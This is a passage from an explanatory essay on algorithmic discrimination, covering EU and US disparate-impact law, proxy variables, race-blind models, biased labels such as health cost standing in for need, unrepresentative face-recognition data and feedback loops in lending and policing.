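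The Amazon résumé tool, which penalised applicants who had attended a women's college, fits the first kind fairly well. Most women never attended one, but virtually everyone who lost points for it was a woman. The same is true of pregnancy, and the Court of Justice has treated refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination since *Dekker* (1990). A penalty for living in a postcode where 70% of residents belong to one ethnic group is different because it also affects the other 30%, so a court would probably apply the indirect test.

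The comparison with unconscious prejudice is weaker. The people who made the old decisions had the prejudice, and a court would have to hold that it passes through the training data to an employer that may only have bought the model. The whole argument is also weaker in the US, where disparate treatment requires intent. An American employer that noticed such a penalty and kept the model because it disfavoured women would have that intent, but one that never checked for the penalty probably would not.

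### What the EU's AI Act adds

These tests apply after someone has suffered a disadvantage. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds earlier duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that sort job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or decide on school admissions. Article 10 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't specify a maximum disparity or a measure of fairness, so providers still have to consult equality law to find out which biases are unlawful.

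A developer cannot check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without some information about ethnicity, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. The restricted categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so developers face fewer obstacles when testing for sex or age bias. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use the restricted categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, not pass it on, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

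The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The equality directives apply in the meantime.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government has been giving up enforcement of the disparate-impact test, which it had applied for half a century. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that the theory is unconstitutional because it pushes institutions to rebalance outcomes by race. According to *Trump's Executive Order*,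 a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, the order told agencies to deprioritise enforcement and pressed them to ask courts to lift existing settlements based on the theory.

The order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect on each protection depends on how much that protection relies on an agency. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds recipients of federal money such as hospitals and universities, is the most vulnerable to the order. Its ban on unjustified disparities exists only in agency regulations, which private parties cannot enforce in court, and the Justice Department rescinded its own such regulations in December 2025.

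The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) told employers how to assess hiring software for adverse impact. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, reports that the agency removed the document from its website after the order. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee on the commission, objected to the commission's change in approach and pointed to biased AI hiring tools.

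The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, when it concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional and reinterpreted all three steps of the test. On its reading, claimants must show from the first pleading onwards that the specific practice caused the disparity. Employers need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related by default. An alternative must work equally well after accounting for its cost, and a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness defeats the claim.

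Parts of this reading fit the statute poorly. Congress stated in 1991 that it meant to codify "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had used the term in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, but the Office relies heavily on later cases about housing and voting. Congress also told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but the Office takes its requirement that an alternative be equally effective from *Wards Cove* itself. The Office has some support for this because the passage it relies on quotes a 1988 opinion, though only four justices had joined that part of the opinion.

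If courts accepted the Office's reading, almost any hiring model would pass the second step. Training picks out whatever predicts the label, so a model trained on a plausible measure of performance is at least "helpful". Claims would then depend on the third step, where an applicant would need access to the model or its data to show that an equally good version existed.

For now, the opinion states the administration's view and does not bind judges. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns employers that they can still face liability, and private claims continue, including those against a hiring software supplier in *Mobley v. Workday*. The Office left age discrimination out of its analysis because the Constitution gives age less protection than race.

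The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official support but has not disappeared. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, removed the guidelines from its regulations after the June opinion. The EEOC has sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the EEOC had apparently not issued it by early December. Courts could keep using the ratio as a rule of thumb even after a rescission, because the statute still requires some measure of disparity.

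### Credit, housing and the states

In credit, the dispute is over whether the statute ever contained a disparate-impact test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The regulation implementing the act had long endorsed an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact, and cited the act's legislative history. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the test from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Under the new wording, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), the act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

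The bureau's argument from the text is reasonable. The Supreme Court found disparate impact in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act partly because both contain phrases about effects. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the housing statute covers acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. But Congress passed it soon after *Griggs*, and regulators read it for decades to cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

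The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. The other plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders test their models for bias and so have a commercial interest in the outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are scheduled to continue into December 2026.

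American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* concludes that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. That is too broad for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act also covers. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under that act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), but required proof that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. If the new rule survives and state law permits, a bank that drops all testing may be safe from such claims over its car loans but still face them over its home loans.

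Several states keep the disparate impact test in their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's civil rights regulations apply disparate impact to automated hiring, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools that reports the ratio used in the four-fifths rule but sets no minimum. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact, but the state has replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027.

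These state laws may face a federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 directs the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

### Should there be liability without intent?

Critics of disparate impact point out that almost every requirement affects some groups more than others. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers must then choose between defending ordinary practices in court and adjusting their figures by race. Defending them is expensive. The 1978 guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for just one type of validation study. An employer may also be held responsible for gaps that schools or other institutions created. Automated testing strengthens the objection, because a developer who checks 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level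 has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" disparity in a model that has none.

The Office's main example of this pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that the city had no strong basis for that fear and had itself discriminated by acting on it. The case shows that the pressure is real, but also that existing law already punishes employers who give in to it too readily. It says little about how often they do. (Whether the Constitution permits such pressure at all is a separate argument.)

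Supporters reply that an employer can respond without a quota by dropping a requirement that does nothing for the business, as Duke Power could have done. A disparity alone is not unlawful under any version of the test, because the employer can always try to justify it. The test also catches discriminatory intent that nobody can prove, and even the Office accepts that purpose.

Learned systems strengthen the supporters' case, because a rule based entirely on intent would require proof of an intention that may never have existed. Such a rule would also give a lender a reason not to look for disparities, since what it found could become evidence against it. The critics' worry about cost is weaker where a developer can compare many versions of a model inexpensively, although the comparison still depends on having a reliable label. Their objection to answering for other people's injustices still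 has some force for a lender whose model accurately predicts repayment and for which no fairer version exists. But that lender has a good defence under the three-step test as Congress wrote it.

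## Why removing race or sex from the data does not remove discrimination

A model can discriminate by race even when race is kept out of its inputs. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives a hypothetical example. A bank uses a machine learning system to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it withholds applicants' race from the system. Yet its approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. When the system is given ten genuine applications that a panel of human judges considers equally good, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

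If five of the ten were white and the system had picked five at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 252. The bank could still argue that the judges overlooked something relevant to repayment, but it could no longer say that discrimination is impossible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that if the system is a complicated neural network, it may be impossible to find out how it sorts applicants by race. If it is a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that a person can read, an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas.

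### How an address can carry race

Suppose a bank has files on 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 90% live in the north of the city, and in group B, 90% live in the south. Loan officers approved 70% of applicants from A and 40% from B, and these rates were the same in both areas. The bank now trains a model to predict approval and gives it only the area. The model learns the average approval rate in each:

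north: (450 × 0.70 + 50 × 0.40) / 500 = 67%

south: (50 × 0.70 + 450 × 0.40) / 500 = 43%

Since 90% of A get the northern figure and 10% the southern one, the average prediction for A is 64.6%. For B it is 45.4%. The officers' gap of 30 points shrinks to 19. The 50 members of A who live in the south now lose out too, since their predicted chance of approval falls from 70% to 43%.

The more segregated the city is, the more of the gap remains. With two groups and two areas of equal size, the remaining gap is the original gap times the square of the difference between the shares of each group living in the north, here 30 × (0.9 − 0.1)², or about 19 points. A 99 to 1 split would leave almost 29 of the 30 points, and a 60 to 40 split would leave only about one.

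Applying a threshold to these predictions can make the gap much wider. If the bank lends to everyone whose prediction is above 50%, it approves every applicant in the north and refuses every applicant in the south. Then 90% of A and 10% of B get loans, a gap of 80 percentage points, compared with 30 under the officers.

If the model also had each applicant's group, it would give the area no weight, because the area made no difference within either group. The area becomes useful only when the bank removes the group. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) calls this substitution, where a model uses one input because another is unavailable. *Algorithmic Bias*, by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, explains that when a model can't use the protected attribute, the next best thing is whatever correlates with it.

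Real files contain many such inputs. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's usual supermarket, which also divides the groups 90 to 10 and is unrelated to area within each group. The gap rises from 19 points to 23, and a third input of the same kind raises it to 27. Weaker inputs also add up. One that divides the groups 60 to 40 restores about one point by itself, but ten together restore about nine. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding, because deleting the field still leaves the attribute in the remaining data several times over.

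### What makes an input a proxy

In this example the area is clearly a proxy for the group. Real inputs are harder to classify, and a developer who wants to remove every proxy needs to know what counts as one. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, programmers have no agreed definition and rely on intuition. Their intuition may be wrong, because online purchases or location data can correlate with race more closely than a postcode does.

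The table applies five definitions to three inputs: postcode in lending, a minimum height for firefighters, and attendance at a historically Black college (an American college founded to educate Black students when most others excluded them).

| An input is a proxy if… | Postcode | Minimum height | Historically Black college |
|---|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the attribute | Yes, in a segregated city | Yes | Partly, since most Black applicants went elsewhere |
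| the attribute helps to cause it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute | No, since it also tracks wealth | No, if height also matters among women | Yes, if it predicts nothing among Black applicants |
| past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Yes | No | Yes |
| the designer chose it to select by the attribute | Only if the lender did | Only if the fire service did | Only if the employer did |

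The simplest definition of a proxy is an input that correlates with a protected attribute, but correlation comes in degrees, and one value of an input can reveal much more than another. With the heights from the earlier factory example and equal numbers of male and female applicants, 90% of those who meet a 175 cm minimum would be men. Having graduated from a historically Black college is strong evidence that someone is Black, but not having attended one is only weak evidence of anybody's race. The US Supreme Court faced a similar asymmetry in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs. Nearly all veterans were men, but the Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many non-veterans were also men. Tschantz also warns that so many inputs correlate with protected attributes that an auditor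 could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any of them a proxy.

A causal definition of a proxy rules out coincidental correlations but little else. Race affects income, and income affects who gets a loan, so income would count as a proxy for race. It helps to also ask a narrower causal question, which is whether the model uses the input. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes one test for whether an input can stand in for an attribute and another for whether it is used that way.

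The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define a proxy by why it predicts the outcome. Suppose the law forbids a life insurer to use genetic tests, and its model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts claims only through its correlation with the disease. A developer can test for this by holding the attribute fixed and checking whether the input still predicts anything. In the neighbourhood example it does not, so the area is a pure proxy. A real postcode usually still predicts the outcome, because it also tracks wealth and income, so it does not count as a pure proxy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, considers this a defect in the definition, because a lender relying on postcodes is the first example most people think of.

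Johnson's later work, which Hellman quotes, counts an input as a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. This definition covers postcodes in segregated cities and historically Black colleges, even if no correlation remains today. It doesn't cover height or the Facebook group, which people with the disease might form in a perfectly just society. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* compares assuming that women are too weak to be firefighters with giving every applicant a fitness test. Such a test would also show which short applicants can do the job, which is a better argument against a height minimum than calling height a proxy.

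Under the last definition, whether a variable is a proxy depends only on the designer's purpose. The Court took this view in *Feeney*, where it asked whether the legislature had favoured veterans "because of" the effect on women or "in spite of" it. Learned models would then contain almost no proxies, because nobody chose their weights. But the definition can also condemn well-meant choices. A Justice Department memorandum of July 2025 says that neutral criteria, such as "lived experience", are unlawful if universities and other recipients of federal money use them to advantage people by race.

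Hellman argues that all these definitions match ways people use the word, so studying the word further will not settle which one is right. The useful question is when the law or morality should treat the input as if it were the attribute, and the answer depends on why the attribute is protected. Hellman thinks it is protected because of what unequal treatment expresses. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same as marking down women, and the argument extends easily to historically Black colleges. Postcode is a less clear case, but the history of redlining gives its use some of the same meaning. This approach gives sensible results in these cases, but a developer cannot compute what using an input expresses. Prince and Schwarcz's test is easier to run, provided the developer has a record of the attribute.

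### When the attribute is more than a label

Lily Hu questions the debate's underlying assumption that race is separate from its proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. A model with no data on sex learns that people who studied mathematics make successful programmers. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If part of being a man is being treated as someone likely to study mathematics, then the model already has information about sex, even without a field for it.

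This view has some historical support. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes how Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India and a US Army veteran, sought citizenship when the law restricted naturalization to white people and people of African descent. The question put to the Supreme Court described him by caste, ancestry and birthplace, and the Court decided in 1923 that he was not white. These features, which a programmer might now list as proxies for race, were part of the evidence of a person's race.

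If Hu is right, deleting the race field cannot make a model blind to race. Naftali Weinberger objects that researchers can still study discrimination causally if they look at the signals of race, such as a name, that a decision-maker responds to. Hu's view also gives a lender little guidance, because if income, address and arrest record are all part of what race is, the lender still has to decide which of them it may use. Hellman points out that the dispute often makes no practical difference. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users should have to meet the same standard whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it.

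### The case for blindness

Despite these problems, *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* reports that most machine learning systems in the US leave race out, and there are good reasons for this. Anyone can check whether a table has a column for race, without statistical expertise or a theory of proxies, and a lender without the column cannot quietly misuse it later.

A model that is blind to race and sex also guarantees a kind of equal treatment, since two applicants with identical files get identical scores. This can be worth some loss of accuracy. Airports scan everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people see this as fair and may object to extra checks on those who seem riskier. If a lender's model does use race, a borrower may learn that she would have been offered a better rate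 if she had been white, and she could not make quite the same complaint about a blind model.

A company that uses race as an input risks a claim of direct discrimination, whereas one that leaves it out can usually try to justify its model.

Blindness helped in the neighbourhood example, reducing the disparity from 30 points to 19. It helped because the one input was imprecise, and the benefit shrinks as the bank adds more data.

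### What blindness costs

A bank that does not know its applicants' race cannot compare approval rates by race. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story the statistics exist, so somebody must have recorded or estimated race. US credit rules have long barred most lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. A model can infer race from the same kinds of data. A lender can avoid the testing problem by keeping race out of the model but storing it in a separate file for testing, which preserves most of the advantages above.

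Keeping the attribute in a separate file does not help if the model needs it to make accurate predictions. Women generally reoffend less often than men with similar records. Suppose that among people with a certain record, 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend, and that four out of five of these people are men. A score that ignores sex gives everyone 46%. If the court detains anyone above 40%, it detains all the women, although only 30% of them would reoffend. Other inputs that track sex would correct some of this error, so removing sex does the most harm when no other input reveals it.

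Adding sex to the score would help the women and raise the men's score from 46% to 50%, so a man could complain that the court holds his sex against him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected such a complaint about COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, reasoning that using sex made the score more accurate. Employers cannot rely on that argument, as the *Manhart* pension case shows. Accuracy seems a stronger reason when the alternative is to jail women for a risk that comes mostly from men, but it does not remove the men's objection.

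Blindness during training also removes a means of repair. If the bank in the neighbourhood example trained its model with the groups included, the model would learn that area has no effect of its own. The bank could then give everyone the average of the two groups' rates, which is 55% in both areas, and the gap would disappear. A model that never had the groups cannot separate their effect from that of the area. (Whether the law permits a bank to use race in this way is a separate question.)

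### Striking out an input

Written rules can contain proxies too, but a person who finds one can remove it for good. If a fire service deletes "at least 175 cm" from its requirements, the other requirements stay the same. If someone at St George's had deleted the penalty for a foreign birthplace, the program would not have raised the penalty for a foreign surname to compensate.

When an input is removed, retraining can make the model rely more on the inputs that remain. In the version of the neighbourhood example with three inputs, the gap was 27 points. If the bank removes the supermarket input and retrains, the model relies more on the other two, and the gap falls only to 23. Removing a second input lowers it to 19. The gap closes only when the bank removes the last input, and the model then gives every applicant the same score.

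The bank in that example loses nothing useful, because its inputs predicted approval only through the group. Usually an input also carries information that the decision-maker has good reason to want. Johnson describes a philosophy department that hides applicants' names to keep sex from influencing its hiring, then relies on their publications. Women write about 14 to 16% of published papers in philosophy but make up around 25% of its faculty, so relying on publications partly brings sex back into the decision. If the department ignores publications, it becomes worse at finding candidates who would succeed by the profession's usual standards. Those standards may themselves favour men, in which case the department also has to reconsider what it is trying to predict.

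## Biased labels, unrepresentative data and feedback

Three faults in training data can make a system discriminate, and each has its own cause and remedy. First, the label, which is what the model learns to predict, may record something other than what the decision-maker cares about. Second, the data may include too few people from some group, or poorer information about them. Third, the system's own decisions may determine which outcomes can be recorded, so its mistakes carry over into the data for the next version.

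### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-documented case of a poor label is a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider for enrolment.

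The program did not use race. Its inputs were age, sex, diagnoses, medications, costs and other data from a year of insurance claims, and its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

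Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicts cost accurately has to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

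To measure the effect, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often quote this as the result of fixing the algorithm, but no model that the researchers trained came close to it. They trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the label:

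| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last two columns give the shares for everyone in the highest-risk group. Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants to save money. But care management does not reduce overall spending, according to evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite. It mainly prevents medical crises, so even a hospital concerned with money would have had reason to prefer avoidable cost as the label.

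The program's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Optum publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also consider other information when choosing patients, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Health systems do use such information, but it made little difference at this hospital, where 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

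New York regulators wrote to Optum's parent company that the algorithm appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. This seems to have had little effect on the industry. Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive tools and that fewer than half of those had checked them for bias.

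### Arrests and job ratings

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the fault because the hospital also held diagnoses and laboratory results. Nobody has a comparable record of who commits crimes. Tools that predict reoffending therefore usually learn from arrests, which depend on where the police look for crime as well as on what people do.

Suppose that 20% of group A and 20% of group B commit an offence in a given year. The police catch a quarter of the offenders in A and half of those in B, so they arrest 5% of A and 10% of B. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate B as twice as risky, although the two groups offend equally often. Testing the model on next year's arrests will confirm its predictions, because the police will still catch a larger share of the offenders in B.

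Now suppose that 10% of A and 20% of B offend, and the police catch half of the offenders in each group, so they again arrest 5% of A and 10% of B. The two situations can produce identical files, so no calculation on the files can reveal which one is real. An investigator needs evidence from outside the files, such as surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed.

More data of the same kind does not correct biased labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) distinguishes label noise (general disagreement between the recorded and intended labels) from label bias (systematic errors tied to a particular group, annotator or tool). Random errors tend to cancel out as the dataset grows, but errors that consistently go against one group do not. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) warns that developers will probably miss label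 bias if their training and test data share it, and advises them to compare several possible labels.

To measure reoffending, some researchers prefer to count only arrests for violent crime, which they think depend less on how heavily the police patrol an area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this option. This measure probably reduces the bias, but violent crimes are rarer, so the model has fewer positive cases to learn from.

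Employers face a similar problem when they train a model on past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings. Supervisors might call a woman unreliable for missing a few days of work but excuse a man who missed as many. A model trained to predict their ratings would learn this double standard. The number of days missed would be a better label because supervisors' opinions do not affect it. Sales figures are more open to bias than days missed, since managers may give the best clients to their favourites.

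Comparing labels does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the health-cost case and found that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But a method like this can only choose among outcomes that someone has recorded, so it cannot help an employer that has kept only ratings.

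### Too few records, or poorer ones

A model can also work badly for a group even when every label is correct. Training reduces the total error, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose a lender has files on 1,000 borrowers with irregular incomes, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The repayment rate was 40% in group A and 80% in group B, where many borrowers work in seasonal trades with predictable busy months. If the model's only input is that a borrower's income is irregular, it predicts a 44% chance of repayment for everyone, which is nearly right for group A and much too low for group B.

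If the lender collects more files until it has 900 from each group, the prediction becomes 60%, which is wrong for both. The extra files help only if the model has an input that separates the cases, such as the borrower's trade. This may partly explain why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* finds that adding training data from disadvantaged groups often brings little improvement. It recommends saving such data for testing, where a small sample can make a group's error rate look much better or worse than it is.

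"Representative" data can mean a sample that matches the population's proportions, or one that contains enough people from each group for the model to be equally reliable for all of them. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a proportional sample of 1,000 people contains only ten of its members.

Face recognition is the best-known example of unrepresentative data. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three leading commercial tools made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin, and the most on dark-skinned women. They blamed training data with too few of these faces. Other researchers traced the gap between the sexes to the use of celebrity photographs in training. Female celebrities wear more make-up than most women, so the tools had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female. If that is right, adding more photographs of female celebrities would not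 help.

Accuracy for these groups has improved since 2018, but large gaps remain in some systems that the police use. British police run about 25,000 searches a month that compare images from sources such as CCTV and phones with photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the search software, made by Cognitec, for the Home Office. It measured the false positive rate, which is the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, a difference that would not have shown up in a comparison of racial groups alone.

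Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* notes that these rates come from a lower accuracy setting. They therefore do not describe every search. But Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully campaigned to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Better training data would not have changed that part of the problem, which came from a choice about which errors to accept.

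Cognitec said later versions had greatly reduced the bias, and the Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias. In November 2026, however, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators also did not know that they needed further evidence before acting on a match. Tests of error rates measure such gaps but do not explain them, so thin training data is a plausible but unestablished cause in the British case.

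Sometimes a group has enough records, but those records contain less information than other groups' records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines family history of disease, which medical records report less fully for Black patients. An entry of "no family history" is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for them. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Better record-keeping would address the cause, but it would take years to help patients whose histories are missing now.

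### Decisions that shape the next data

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a mistake permanent. For example, if a bank lends only to types of applicant whose estimated repayment rate is at least 80%, and it wrongly estimates a lower rate for one type, it will stop lending to them and get no new repayment data that could correct the estimate.

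1. The bank has lent to ten people from group B with short credit histories. Seven of them repaid, so its model estimates a rate of 70%.
2. The true rate for such applicants is 90%, and the bank happened to pick an unlucky ten.
3. The bank now refuses everyone of this type.
4. It therefore sees no new outcomes, and when it retrains the model, the estimate is still 70%.

A result below 80% would happen by chance about 7% of the time with ten borrowers, but less than 0.1% of the time with 100. A bank is therefore much more likely to exclude a small group because of chance. If the bank overestimates a group, it will lend to its members, see the defaults and correct its model. If it underestimates a group and stops lending to its members, it will not get the repayment data that would reveal the mistake. Its own tests will not reveal it either, because they include only people who received loans.

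One remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the bank lent to 50 of them, it could expect 45 to repay, which would raise its estimate to 87% and end the exclusion. But if the original 70% had been right, about 15 of the 50 would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank. Smaller trial loans would limit the harm.

Police forces do get new records, but they get most of them from the places where they send patrols. Suppose that two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime. The force has ten patrols, and each one records five offences a month wherever it goes. If six patrols start in East and four in West, they record 30 offences and 20. A model trained on these records estimates that East has 60% of the crime. If the force divides its patrols in proportion, it will send six to East again, and the false difference will last indefinitely.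 If it instead moves one patrol each month to the district with more recorded crime, the difference grows:

| Month | Patrols in East and West | Offences recorded in East and West | East's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 80% |
| 4 | 9 and 1 | 45 and 5 | 90% |

The force might take this as proof that the model works, since it predicted more crime in East and the patrols found it. Dividing the number of offences by the number of patrols would expose the error, because every patrol records five offences. In practice the loop is usually weaker, because each extra patrol in a district finds less than the one before, and the public also reports crimes where there are no patrols. A force can weaken the loop further by sending some patrols to randomly chosen places.

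Obermeyer describes a similar danger in health insurance. If insurers train a model on past decisions in which staff unjustly refused some patients' claims, patients like them will "have their claims denied by AI at scale, forever", unless someone changes the model's objective.

### When the recorded difference is real

Some disparities between groups in the data are real. If past injustice has left Black borrowers poorer and they default more often as a result, a bank's records of those defaults are correct, and a better label for repayment would show the same disparity. A designer who assumes that every disparity comes from label bias will change accurate data.

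Real differences and measurement errors usually occur together, and a designer may not know how much of a gap is due to each. In the arrest example, B's true rate of offending could be anywhere from double A's, if the police are equally likely to catch offenders in A and B, to the same as A's, if they are twice as likely to catch offenders in B. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends this kind of sensitivity test, in which a designer varies an assumption that the data cannot settle and sees how much the conclusion changes. If a plausible assumption would change a decision from detaining someone to releasing them, that is a strong reason not to rely on the score.

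When a difference between groups is real, the right response depends on how the decision affects people. The Black patients in the hospital study were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients. Injustice probably explains part of this difference, but recording the difference accurately directs more care to the people harmed. An accurate prediction that someone will default on a loan may instead compound the injustice if it leads the lender to refuse them.

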